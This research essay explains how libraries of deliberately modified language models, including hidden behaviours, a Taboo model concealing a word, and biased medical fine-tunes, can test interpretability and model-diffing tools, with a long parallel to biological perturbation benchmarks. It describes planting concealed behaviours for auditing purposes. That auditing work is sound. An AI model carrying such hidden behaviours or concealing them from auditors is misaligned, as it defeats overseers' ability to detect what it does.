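# Using libraries of known model modifications to test feature-discovery and model-comparison methods

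## The idea and the concepts it needs

A library of known model modifications is a collection of AI models that researchers have changed on purpose, with a record of each change. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has produced many tools intended to find what a model represents internally or what differs between two versions of a model. Researchers can test these tools on the models in the library and compare the results with the record, which gives at least part of the correct answer.

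Such problems are scarce. An automatic training process sets a language model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that makes up the model. The developers choose the process and the data, but they don't know what the model ends up representing. So when a tool reports that a model contains a feature for flattery, or that the latest round of training added one, there is no known answer to check the report against.

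In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) compared a full-size model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with its base model. They used a crosscoder, a tool that learns one shared dictionary of features for two models. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand seemed to belong only to Claude 3 Sonnet, and a similar number only to the base model. A few of these made good sense, but most did not, at least at first reading. They could be real changes that nobody has a name for or artifacts of the method, and the comparison alone is not enough to determine which. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating such features as hypotheses, because crosscoders have already produced false ones.

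The proposed remedy is to test methods on models that researchers have deliberately changed in a known way. They train a model to do something specific, record the change, and give the model without the record to whoever runs the method. They then check which methods recover the recorded change. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, described an early form of this test called the "auditing game", which an interpretability team at OpenAI was using to measure its own progress. One researcher alters an image classifier so that, for instance, it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague must then identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

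The same approach works outside interpretability. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing how models' answers vary across simulated personas, plants known effects in real answers, because with real answers alone nobody can tell whether a flagged effect is correct. It also builds datasets with no planted effect of the kind the methods look for, so that every flag is a false positive and can be counted.

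### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These numbers are its activations. Every layer reads the current list and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the list after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

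where the attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the list once attention has added its share, and the MLP part transforms the list at a single position. In the phrase "river bank", attention is what lets the numbers for "bank" pick up, from "river", that no money is involved.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and therefore the activations. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, fine-tuned models on medical exam questions to make them lean towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman.

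Changing every weight is expensive, and so is storing the result, so many research groups train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays as it is, and training learns a correction built from two thin matrices, $W = W_0 + s\,BA$. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a full correction has 16 million entries. A correction of rank 8 needs 64,000. The scale $s$ is useful in its own right. Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying it by some $q$ between 0 and 1 gives exactly the model one would get by averaging the original and the fine-tuned weights:

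$$W_q = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

At $q=0$ this is the base model, and at $q=1$ it is the fully modified model. One training run therefore gives a series of modifications of graded strength, though the behaviour may not grow evenly with $q$.

The methods are usually used to find features in these numbers. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal role in the model's expression of it. The simplest such structure is a direction, $\phi$, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Refusal is the standard example. The average of the activations over prompts that a model refuses, minus the average over similar prompts that it answers, is a direction that tracks refusal. According to the survey, the same concept may also be represented in other layers, or in curved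 structures that no single direction captures, so a method can find something real that isn't what the label describes.

### The methods under test

Single neurons are poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to get around this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, $h \approx Dz$, where most of the coefficients $z$ are zero. In its standard form, training minimises

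$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

so that poor reconstructions cost something, and so does using many entries. An activation of 4,000 numbers might come out as a sum of forty entries from a dictionary of 32,000. Nobody tells the network which features to look for, which makes this feature discovery. People, or other models, name the entries afterwards by reading the text on which each one becomes active. With a close relative of the method, Lindsey and colleagues found an entry for words that mark something out as unique, such as "special" and "exceptional". The name is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even where the entry is sound.

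The logit lens is much cruder. In its last step, a model multiplies its activations by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer $\ell$, computing $W_U h_\ell$. For example, when a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, the lens may show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place only at the end. The lens can miss information because middle layers need not store it in a format that $W_U$ can decode. It also shows only what someone could read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses.

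Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They demonstrated this on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it must lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. In that case, a high score measures how well the oracle recovers the prompt. A planted secret is therefore a fair test only if the prompt and the conversation don't give it away.

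Steering changes the model's activations, while the logit lens and the oracle only read them. It adds a vector to the activations as the model generates text, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the refusal direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply. This is evidence that the direction has a causal effect, but weaker evidence that it *means* refusal, since one vector can affect several features at once.

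Model diffing means comparing two related models to find what changed between them. The name comes from software, where programmers review a new version by reading its "diff", a list of the edits since the last one. Lindsey and colleagues trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. A 2019 post by evhub describing that team's work is an early public use of the phrase. The hope was that a safety auditor could concentrate on what had changed since a previously deployed model.

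In one example from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers compared the activations of a model fine-tuned on precise cake-baking techniques with those of its base model, using text unrelated to baking. Translated into tokens, the difference gave words like "precision" and "cake". Steering with it produced text that opened like a baking manual. Diffing can also use only the models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' responses differ, and this did about as well as a method built on sparse autoencoders. Testing only white-box tools, which need access to a model's internals, on a library will miss such competitors.

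### Perturbed cells and model organisms

Biologists have long worked this way. In a perturbation experiment, they disturb cells or animals in a known way, such as by giving a drug or switching off a gene, and compare the result with an undisturbed control. The essay *on model organisms 1* gives the textbook example. If brown mice turn white when a gene is knocked out, the gene probably had something to do with pigment, although it could have made the pigment, carried an ingredient or switched on some other gene. Biologists now run such experiments at scale. *MorphoCLIP* (2026) describes the Cell Painting assay, in which fluorescent stains mark the main structures of a cell and a microscope records a five-channel image. The CPJUMP1 benchmark uses these images to test whether a computer model can recover the relationships among a large set of drug treatments, gene knockouts and gene overexpressions,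 including drugs and edits matched to the same gene. The annotations used as the answer key contain errors, and *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) notes that no such benchmark can be more reliable than its annotations.

AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" from biology and changed its meaning. Wang and colleagues use it to mean a language model fine-tuned to exhibit a specific behaviour. *on model organisms 1* objects that a biologist's model organism is an ordinary mouse or weed, and that the AI kind is more like a mouse strain that reliably develops something resembling a human disease. The essay suggests instead distinguishing knockouts, where researchers intervene in training and observe the effects, from "trait models", where they pick a trait and train until it appears.

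The usage is probably too settled to change, but the distinction matters for a library. A knockout comes with a reliable record of what the researchers did, while a trait model comes with a statement of what they wanted, so somebody still has to check that the model has the intended trait.

### From modification to conclusion

In any test of this kind, someone modifies a model, labels the modification, runs the method being tested, scores its output against the label, and draws a conclusion. An error at any step carries over into the later ones.

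In the arthritis model, the modification is the fine-tuning run, and the label is a sentence such as "favours rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman". The label needs to be checked with measurements because training may not produce the intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure how often the model picks the biased answer on cases that contain the trigger (the expression rate), and how often it does so on cases that differ only in lacking the trigger. The label is accurate if the expression rate is high and the other rate is low. If both are high, the model has learned to favour rheumatoid arthritis whether or not the trigger is present, and a method that correctly reported this would lose marks because its answer would not match the label.

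The method might be the logit lens, or an investigator agent, meaning a language model given tools and asked to work out what was planted. The score is often another language model's judgement of how well the report matches the label. Here too a correct finding can count as an error. *Pando* (2026) released models fine-tuned to give yes-or-no decisions, for example on whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues found that one of these models gives no rationale when asked to explain a decision. An agent that reported "this model has stopped explaining itself" would have found a true change but received no credit. "This method finds biases" is also a much larger conclusion than "this method found this bias in this model", though it is tempting to move from the second to the first.

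Scores also get muddled because people ask a library three rather different questions.

*Was any change detected?* This is the easiest question to answer. Wang and colleagues show a judge model worked solutions to maths problems, some from the modified model and some from its base model, and ask which is which. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Much higher accuracy means that the training changed something, but doesn't show whether the change concerns arthritis. Interpreting the result also requires a null modification, a model that went through the same kind of training with nothing planted, because training alone can cause detectable changes.

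*Was the planted change identified?* The cake example qualifies, because somebody who had never seen the training data could name its subject.

Checking whether a method found the internal mechanism is far harder. Barez and colleagues imagine a feature for "confessing previous faults" that turns up in a fine-tuned model and not in the original. Finding it doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses it, and the original might still have a similar feature that the method missed. The label usually won't help either. *Pando*'s models follow decision trees that the researchers generated at random, so the intended rule is known exactly. But the training fixed only which answers the models should give, and two models could compute the same tree in different ways. A library of fine-tuned models therefore mostly can't show which mechanism is correct, and the evidence has to come from interventions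 such as steering.

### The parts that already exist

Much of what a library needs is already public. *Pando* has 720 models, with trees one to four levels deep over ten input fields, and its release includes the evaluation code. *AuditBench* (2026) adds 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours, along with an investigator agent. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted each of three harmless quirks in the same small model using up to seven recipes. Versions of the same quirk planted by different recipes are sister modifications, like two gene-editing guides that target the same gene. Wang and colleagues have released their arthritis model and two others, one biased by the patient's age and one by race.

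Research groups have also begun to use each other's material. *Diff Mining* (2026) tested a new diffing method on an earlier team's benchmark and agent, and Wang and colleagues re-examined *Pando* and the *Lottery* models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) came closest to a genetic screen in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*. They set elements of models' weight matrices to their maximum or minimum values and observed how performance changed. Their aim was to map what the parameters do, not to test interpretability tools.

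The labels on existing modified models are often incomplete. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier projects. All of them reported how often the target behaviour appears, but only four fully reported whether the models had kept their general knowledge, and none fully reported whether they could still hold a normal conversation. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues found no established criteria for evaluating the diffing approaches they compared. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the help a tool gives on implanted behaviours transfers to behaviours that arose naturally.

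No published library appears to combine several kinds of modification of the same base models, sister and null modifications for each, checked labels, and one scoring procedure, with the labels hidden, for both feature discovery and model diffing.

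## How biologists test measurements on perturbations with known targets

Biologists have been matching perturbations by their profiles for more than twenty years. A profile is a long list of measurements from one sample of cells, and two perturbations that act on the same part of the cell should produce similar profiles. In *The Connectivity Map* (2006), Lamb and colleagues treated cultured human cells with drugs, measured how active the cells' genes were, and released the profiles with software for searching them. A chemist could then profile a poorly understood new compound and look up which known drugs it resembled.

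The pilot covered 164 drugs in three cancer cell lines. Subramanian, Narayan and colleagues (2017), in *A Next Generation Connectivity Map*, enlarged it to 1.3 million profiles of 42,080 drugs and other reagents. They could afford this because they measured only 978 genes and inferred most of the others. They also checked the data for 58,820 relationships expected from known pharmacology, such as a drug having a similar effect to loss of the protein it blocks. They recovered 45% of these on average in a single cell line and 63% when they combined nine.

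The Connectivity Map is mainly a lookup resource. Chandrasekaran, Cimini and colleagues built the Cell Painting benchmark CPJUMP1 specifically for comparing methods (*Three million images and morphological profiles of cells*, 2024).

### What went into CPJUMP1

The team first chose compounds from a Broad Institute catalogue that lists approved, clinical-trial and laboratory compounds with their annotated targets. They picked compounds so that each target protein had at least two acting on it. They also wanted targets from many gene families, because a method that works only on the best-studied families isn't much use. They then selected the genes that encode the annotated targets. With controls added, the final list of 303 compounds and 160 genes fitted onto three 384-well plates.

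The team then perturbed each gene in two directions. A CRISPR guide directs an enzyme to cut a gene, which knocks it out, and all but 15 of the genes have two guides. An overexpression reagent, called an ORF, makes the cell produce more of the gene's product, and each gene has one. A typical gene therefore has five perturbations labeled as targeting it: two compounds, two guides and one ORF.

Two guides for the same gene are sisters, as are two compounds with the same target. Two samples treated with the same guide share all its effects, including side effects, whereas samples treated with sister guides should share only the effects of targeting the intended gene. Comparing sisters can therefore help separate the target's effects from side effects, which repeating one guide can't do.

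The team photographed cells from two human cancer lines, U2OS (bone) and A549 (lung), at two time points for each type of perturbation. These were 24 and 48 hours after treatment for compounds, 48 and 96 hours for ORFs, and 96 and 144 hours for CRISPR. Even at these CRISPR time points, some protein made before the knockout probably remained.

The negative controls differ by type of perturbation. For compounds, they are the 64 wells on a plate that contain only the solvent. For CRISPR, they are 30 guides, of which 27 match nothing in the human genome and three cut the DNA between genes. Cutting DNA can affect a cell even when no gene is lost, and only those three guides control for this effect. For overexpression, the team used the 15 ORFs with the weakest profiles in an earlier experiment. These are less satisfying controls, since a reagent that looked inactive in one experiment may still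 have an effect.

There are three kinds of positive control, all of them compounds:

- well-studied chemical probes that act very selectively on their target, so that the label is unusually trustworthy;
- compounds that had strongly matched the correct genetic perturbation in earlier imaging experiments, which shows that such matches are possible;
- pairs of compounds whose members had closely resembled each other, and no other pair, in earlier experiments.

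Wells near the edge of a plate tend to behave differently from those in the middle. The team therefore placed two compounds with the same target either both in the outer wells or both in the inner ones, and put the matching genetic reagents in the same zone. This keeps edge effects from making perturbations with the same target look different, though it could still make them look alike when they are all in outer wells. Researchers concerned about this can analyze only the inner wells.

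The experiment produced about three million images of 75 million cells. Software measured 5,792 properties of each cell, such as size, shape and the texture of each stain. To get one profile per well, the team took the median of each property over the well's cells, subtracted the median of the negative controls on the same plate, divided by the controls' spread, and dropped properties that nearly duplicated others.

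### From similarity to a score

The benchmark compares two profiles $x$ and $y$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x^\top y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the profiles point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposites. It doesn't depend on how strong the effect is, so a weak and a strong dose of the same drug can match perfectly if they change the cell in the same proportions. The team used the absolute value where either a similar or an opposite profile would count as a match.

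A cosine of 0.4 means little by itself, because all the profiles in an experiment may resemble one another to some degree. The useful comparison is whether the right profiles are more similar than the wrong ones. Suppose a compound has four replicate wells. Take one as the query, and rank the other three together with the control wells, most similar first. Say the replicates land at ranks 1, 3 and 6. At rank 1, one profile out of one is correct. At rank 3 it is two out of three, and at rank 6 three out of six. The average precision is the mean of these fractions:

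$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{6}\right)\approx 0.72$$

The average precision of a ranking is $\mathrm{AP}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})P_k$, where $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ profiles that are correct and $R_k$ is the share of all correct profiles that appear among the first $k$. A perfect ranking scores 1. The mean average precision is the average of these scores when each replicate is used in turn as the query.

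How impressive a score of 0.72 is depends on how many wrong profiles were in the list. With 64 controls, three replicates can occupy the ranks in 47,905 ways, and only 19 of these, about one in 2,500, score 0.72 or better. With only five controls, 9 of the 56 possible ways score that high, so it happens 16% of the time by chance. To account for this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a permutation test, in which they shuffled each ranked list 100,000 times and counted how often a random order scored at least as high as the real one. They then corrected for testing many perturbations at once. Their main measure, the fraction retrieved, is the share of perturbations that remain significant at the 5% level.

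Kalinin, Arevalo and colleagues (2025), in *A versatile information retrieval framework for evaluating profile strength and similarity*, developed this scoring into a general tool. The score measures different things depending on which profiles are ranked. Ranking a perturbation's replicates against controls measures whether the perturbation had any effect, which they call phenotypic activity. Ranking sisters against other perturbations measures whether perturbations that share a label also share a distinctive profile, which they call phenotypic consistency.

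They also tested the score on simulated profiles, setting how many measurements each perturbation shifted. In most settings it detected at least as many perturbations as three alternative methods. But every method struggled to detect even 20% of the perturbations that shifted only a few measurements out of hundreds or thousands, so even a sound score can miss such narrow changes.

### Four tasks, each harder than the last

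The easiest task is telling a perturbation from the controls. In CPJUMP1, compounds were the easiest to distinguish, followed by CRISPR knockouts and then overexpressed ORFs. Part of that order comes from the plate layout, because replicates of a compound or CRISPR guide were mostly in the same position on every plate, while replicates of an ORF mostly were not. Kalinin and colleagues measured the effect of position in an older set of images with guides for 59 genes. They could tell 88% of the guides from controls when replicates shared a well position on different plates, but only 55% when both the position and the plate differed. A good detection score may therefore partly reflect well position.

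For the next task, matching sisters, Chandrasekaran and colleagues first removed every perturbation that they couldn't distinguish from the controls. Only about 5 to 25% of the remaining compounds matched their sisters, depending on the cell type and time point. For CRISPR reagents, the range was 7 to 17%. The low rate for compounds isn't too surprising, since drugs often hit several proteins. The low rate for CRISPR reagents is more surprising because designers choose a guide's sequence to fit one gene, so its label should be much more accurate than a drug's.

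Cell Painting can give higher retrieval rates than this. On their 59-gene set, Kalinin and colleagues retrieved sister guides at rates of 54 to 92%, depending on the cell line. The two experiments used different genes and numbers of replicates, among other differences, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause. A retrieval rate describes a method on a particular dataset, so quoting it for the method alone is misleading. An older kind of reagent did worse than the guides in either experiment. Subramanian and colleagues found that RNA reagents for silencing the same gene gave profiles barely more alike than random pairs, because off-target effects swamped the intended ones.

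Matching a drug to the gene for its target was harder still, with results only slightly better than chance. Finding a drug's target by other means can take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the CPJUMP1 team thinks even a slightly enriched list of candidates is worth having. That's a fair argument for using the method in drug discovery, but it doesn't justify trusting any individual match.

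The last comparison concerns the direction of effects. Most of the compounds supposedly inhibit their target, so knocking out the target gene should resemble the compound's effect and overexpressing it should have the opposite effect. The knockout and overexpression profiles for the same gene should therefore be opposites, but in both cell types they were slightly positively correlated. Compounds also correlated more positively than negatively with both the knockout and the overexpression of their target gene.

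Some individual matches were as expected. In U2OS cells, the strongest positive match between a drug and a gene paired BI-2536, which inhibits the protein PLK1, with the knockout of PLK1. Other matches were the opposite of what was expected. For example, the effects of pentostatin, annotated as an inhibitor of the enzyme ADA, resembled those of overexpressing ADA. The team suggests this may be because too much of a protein can interfere with its normal function. Feedback within the cell can also cancel or reverse an effect. It was a reasonable theory that inhibiting a protein and overexpressing it would have opposite effects on cells, but nobody had measured at scale how often this held.

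### What a low score can and cannot tell

The CPJUMP1 team give several reasons for the errors in their answer key. About 21% of the compounds have annotated targets in more than one gene family, and other targets are probably still undiscovered. An annotation may come from one type of cell, and the compound may behave differently in another. The team also used a single concentration for every compound, which can't have suited them all. The guides may also have removed different amounts of the protein.

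BI-2536 inhibits both PLK1 and a protein called BRD4, so a label naming BRD4 as a target is correct. But PFI-1, a drug specific to BRD4, left the cells looking much like untreated ones. The visible effect of BI-2536 may therefore come mostly from inhibiting PLK1, in which case the images would contain little evidence of BRD4 inhibition for any method to detect.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues say they can't separate the possible causes of the low matching rates. Wrong labels, side effects, an assay that doesn't show the relevant change, and poor matching methods would all lower the score, so we can't read 17% as the accuracy of a method. The labelled pairs are still more likely than random pairs to match, which is enough to compare two methods on the same data, as long as the label errors don't favour one of them.

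One response is to remove doubtful labels from the list of known targets. Subramanian and colleagues grouped drugs and genetic reagents by mechanism or target, then dropped those that did not resemble the rest of their group, which left 171 classes. This removes bad labels, but it also removes cases where the label was right and the measurement failed, so scoring the method on the remaining members would make it look better than it is. The team instead tested the classes on 137 compounds that they had not used to build them. For 41 of the 54 classes tested, the new compounds matched the expected class in several cell types.

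### Landmarks and larger collections

The makers of the CPJUMP1 set also recommend that other groups who create large datasets include the same compounds and genes as internal controls, or landmarks. A landmark is a perturbation that every laboratory runs, so if its profile differs between two laboratories, its intended target isn't the reason. Seal, Trapotsi and colleagues (2024) report in *A Decade in a Systematic Review* that the consortium had similarly used a plate of 90 compounds, covering 47 mechanisms, to tune the assay, so that it could choose stain concentrations and imaging conditions by measurement instead of by eye.

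Landmarks become more necessary as more laboratories take part. *JUMP Cell Painting chemical dataset* (Chandrasekaran, Seal and colleagues, 2026) describes 115,796 compounds, which twelve laboratories tested on U2OS cells. The Broad Institute's *Dataset Overview* lists about five replicates for each compound. More than 15% of the compounds had a statistically significant effect, and compounds with shared targets often had similar profiles. Reproducibility was 34% lower than in data from a single laboratory. The team consider this reduction modest for so large a collection, but it is still substantial, and CPJUMP1 couldn't have revealed it because all of its data came from one facility.

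In the enlarged Connectivity Map, 92% of established drugs produced a strong response in gene activity, compared with 15% of compounds that nobody had optimised. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the assay is insensitive, because many of those compounds may do little to these cells.

The consortium's genetic data raise a different problem, because many of the matches don't correspond to known relationships. Chandrasekaran, Alix and colleagues (2025), in *Morphological map of under- and overexpression of genes in human cells*, perturbed 15,243 genes and detected an effect for 68% of them. Among pairs of genes with strongly similar or strongly opposite profiles, about half had support in a large database of published relationships, compared with 10% of randomly shuffled pairs. The other half could be errors or discoveries, and the images alone weren't enough to tell which.

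So the team ran further experiments on some of these pairs. The genes MYT1 and RNF41 had strongly opposite knockout profiles but little recorded connection. MYT1 was already known to switch other genes off, and a separate assay in mouse retinas showed that its protein binds the DNA that controls RNF41. Scoring against the database alone would have counted this pair as a false positive.

### Scoring signal and relationships separately

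Celik, Hütter and colleagues (2024), in *Building, benchmarking, and exploring perturbative maps of transcriptional and morphological data*, compared ways of processing such data at whole-genome scale. They built 18 maps from four datasets. Each map holds a profile for each perturbed gene and the similarities between all pairs. They scored single perturbations separately from the relationships between perturbations.

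The signal scores assess perturbations one at a time. One measures how well the replicates of a perturbation agree with each other, and another measures how much they differ from the controls. As a baseline for deciding what counts as a real signal, the team used knockouts of genes that the cell wasn't expressing. Losing such a gene should make no difference, so any change that appears comes from the procedure. One of the four datasets had no such knockouts, so the team couldn't calculate signal scores for it.

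For the relationship score, they ranked all pairs of genes by similarity, kept the most similar 5% and the most opposite 5%, and counted how many known relationships fell among them. With an uninformative map, 10% of the known relationships would. The known relationships came from five databases that overlap very little. Of 143,252 relationships, 29,600 appeared in at least two databases and 54 in all five. A method's score can therefore depend a good deal on which database the scorer uses.

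The two kinds of score were sometimes highest with different processing. In two of the datasets, a stronger correction for batch effects improved recovery of known relationships in most of the databases, while simpler processing did better on signal. One of these datasets had plate layouts that weren't fully randomised. The team suggest that its replicates may have agreed partly because of their position, and that the correction removed some of that agreement. If so, choosing the processing by signal alone would have kept the artifact.

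The relationships a map could recover also depended on the kind of data used to build it. In a comparison of three maps, the one based on gene activity identified 50 protein complexes that both image-based maps missed, many of them involved in controlling which genes are active. The largest image-based map identified four that the other two maps missed, including complexes that help maintain the cell's shape. A map may miss a true relationship only because the relationship's effects aren't visible in the kind of data collected.

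### Sparse autoencoders against a perturbation screen

One line of work tests an interpretability tool against known answers from perturbed cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT, two neural networks that other researchers had trained on the gene activity of roughly 30 million cells each. These networks treat the genes of a cell somewhat as a language model treats the tokens of a text. For each layer of Geneformer, the autoencoder learned 4,608 features, at most 32 of which could be active at once.

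To label each feature, Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes on which it was most active shared a known function, pathway or relationship. 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's had at least one such biological annotation. Kendiukhov also found some causal evidence in Geneformer, where switching off one of 50 well-annotated features typically disturbed the network's output for the annotated genes 2.4 times as much as for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT showed no such difference, perhaps because Kendiukhov had to substitute a constant for the missing original gene-activity values.

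The features look good so far. The harder test used cells from a large screen in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells from each of 100 knockdowns through Geneformer to see which features changed. Forty-eight of the 100 genes encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off, and a public database lists many of their targets. If the network had learned which genes regulate which, turning down a transcription factor should mainly affect features associated with its targets.

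At least one feature changed significantly in 92% of the knockdowns. But the changes matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6%), well below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the network takes the perturbed cell's gene activity as input, and its features can react to a changed input even if the network has learned nothing about regulation.

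The autoencoder's training data came from a single cell line, which may have been too narrow. Kendiukhov retrained it with immune, kidney and lung cells added, and the count rose from three transcription factors to five. None of the original three was among the five, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, which has learned which genes tend to be active together but hardly anything about which genes control others.

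That may well be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The database of targets is incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, so a correct response to an unlisted target would count as a failure. On average only two or three features responded to a knockdown, which gives a statistical test for the right targets very little data. Retraining on more tissues also leaves the autoencoder's design unchanged, including its dictionary size and its limit of 32 active features. Blaming the network with confidence would require a positive control, in which the same autoencoder and test succeed on a second network known to represent regulation.

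## When a perturbation's label is wrong or incomplete

The CPJUMP1 team couldn't tell how much of the dataset's low matching rate came from wrong labels. Other researchers have isolated particular errors, usually by finding a test that would give one result if the label were correct and another if it had that error.

### Drugs that work without their targets

Jason Sheltzer's laboratory, then at Cold Spring Harbor, discovered by accident that some cancer drugs were wrongly labelled. Sheltzer says in an interview, Peggy Wang's *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer*, that the team chose the protein MELK as a positive control. Earlier studies had reported that cancer cells need MELK to grow, and a drug against it was already in clinical trials. But the cells kept growing when the team knocked out the gene, and for a long time the researchers wrongly assumed that their own experiments were at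 fault. The team's 2017 paper, *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, reported that all 13 cancer cell lines they tested could grow without MELK, and that the drug stopped cell division by inhibiting something else.

In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) asked whether MELK was an exception. If a drug kills cancer cells by blocking a protein, the cells must need that protein, and any cell that can live without it should no longer respond to the drug. The team used CRISPR to remove the supposed targets of a set of drugs at various stages of clinical testing. The cells kept dividing, and the drugs killed them as effectively as before. According to a news report by MDedge, this was true of all ten drugs in every knockout line examined. Ricolinostat, for example,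 killed cells that had no HDAC6, the protein it was designed to inhibit.

This shows that a label is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. For one of the drugs, OTS964, the laboratory also found the right label. Its developers intended it to inhibit a protein called PBK, but deleting PBK didn't change how well it worked. Julian, Crozier and colleagues (2025) describe in *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* how the researchers grew cancer cells that resisted the drug and looked for what had changed in them. Every resistant clone had a mutation in another protein, CDK11. When the researchers put these mutations into cells that had never been exposed to OTS964, those cells became resistant too. A crystal structure later showed the drug bound to CDK11.

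OTS964 is fairly selective. At a concentration that blocked 72% of the CDK11 in a cell extract, Julian and colleagues found no significant effect on any other protein in its class, the kinases. OTS964's label, PBK, was wrong, but anyone who discarded the compound for not matching PBK would have lost a useful perturbation.

The resistance mutation also lets researchers check the drug's effects one at a time. OTS964 disrupts how cells edit their RNA and lowers the activity of several DNA repair genes. Both changes went away in cells with the resistant form of CDK11, so both come from inhibiting CDK11. If one had remained, it would have needed another explanation.

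Much of the earlier evidence came from RNA interference, the older silencing technique whose off-target effects had also outweighed the intended ones in the Connectivity Map. The 2017 paper cites an extreme case, a screen for genes whose loss lets cells skip a checkpoint before they divide. All 34 top candidate reagents turned out to lower the amount of Mad2, a protein already known to matter for that checkpoint. The drugs seemed to confirm the RNA interference results because they also killed cancer cells. But a cell can die for many reasons, so killing the same cells is weak evidence that two reagents share a target.

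Lin and colleagues recommend strict genetic tests of a drug's mechanism before it reaches patients. Sheltzer told Peggy Wang that the laboratory uses several guides per gene and a second form of CRISPR that represses a gene without cutting it. For a drug, the main test is whether mutations in the supposed target make cells resistant. However, a knockout removes all of a protein, while a drug may suppress 95% of its activity, which could have a different effect. The experiments also measured only whether cells multiply in a dish, and a protein that they don't need there might still help a tumour build its blood supply. Even so, a perturbation can clearly have a strong and repeatable effect that doesn't come from the target on its label.

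### Cuts that remove more than one gene

CRISPR exposed those errors but introduces another. In *High-resolution genome-wide mapping of chromosome-arm-scale truncations* (2024), Lazar, Celik and colleagues knocked out 17,065 genes in cells from the lining of human umbilical veins. They typically used six guides per gene and 24 replicates per guide, and compared the resulting images by cosine similarity. When they ordered the genes by position along the chromosomes, square blocks of high similarity appeared. Knockouts of genes on the same chromosome arm (the part on one side of the centromere) tended to resemble each other even when the genes had unrelated functions.

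The team called this proximity bias and measured it as the probability that a pair of genes from the same arm is more similar than a pair from different arms. This probability would be 0.5 without any bias, but it was 0.71 in their own data and 0.72 in the JUMP consortium's knockouts of 7,975 genes. The consortium used different cells, a different method of delivering the cutting enzyme and different image-analysis software, so a quirk of one laboratory can't explain the result.

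The likely cause is that a cut sometimes makes the cell lose the rest of the arm, from the cut to the tip. Several findings point this way:

- The bias was usually stronger for genes near the centromere, where a break removes more of the arm.
- In U2OS cells, part of chromosome 5 has fused with part of chromosome 19. The consortium's U2OS data show a block of similarity between those two parts, and the data from umbilical vein cells don't.
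- In two earlier CRISPR datasets that measured gene activity in single cells, between 4 and 25% of the targeted genes showed losses near the cut, more often towards the tip of the arm.
- In three datasets made with the form of CRISPR that represses genes without cutting, the figure was at most 2.6%, with no preference for the tip.

Even where such losses occurred, they affected only 4.3% of the cells on average. That was enough to shape the average profile.

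Using several guides for the same gene doesn't help much here. The guides may have different side effects elsewhere in the genome, but they all cut near the same place and can all remove the same stretch of chromosome. Their agreement would then look like good evidence for the label. A general control for cutting isn't sufficient either, because a cut on one chromosome arm doesn't show what a cut on another would remove.

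The bias also made some known biology look easier to recover than it was. Like Celik and colleagues, Lazar and colleagues counted the known relationships among the gene pairs with the most similar and most opposite profiles. Some genes that work together lie on the same chromosome arm. If truncation makes their profiles similar, the pair counts as a success, even though the similarity may come entirely from the genes' location.

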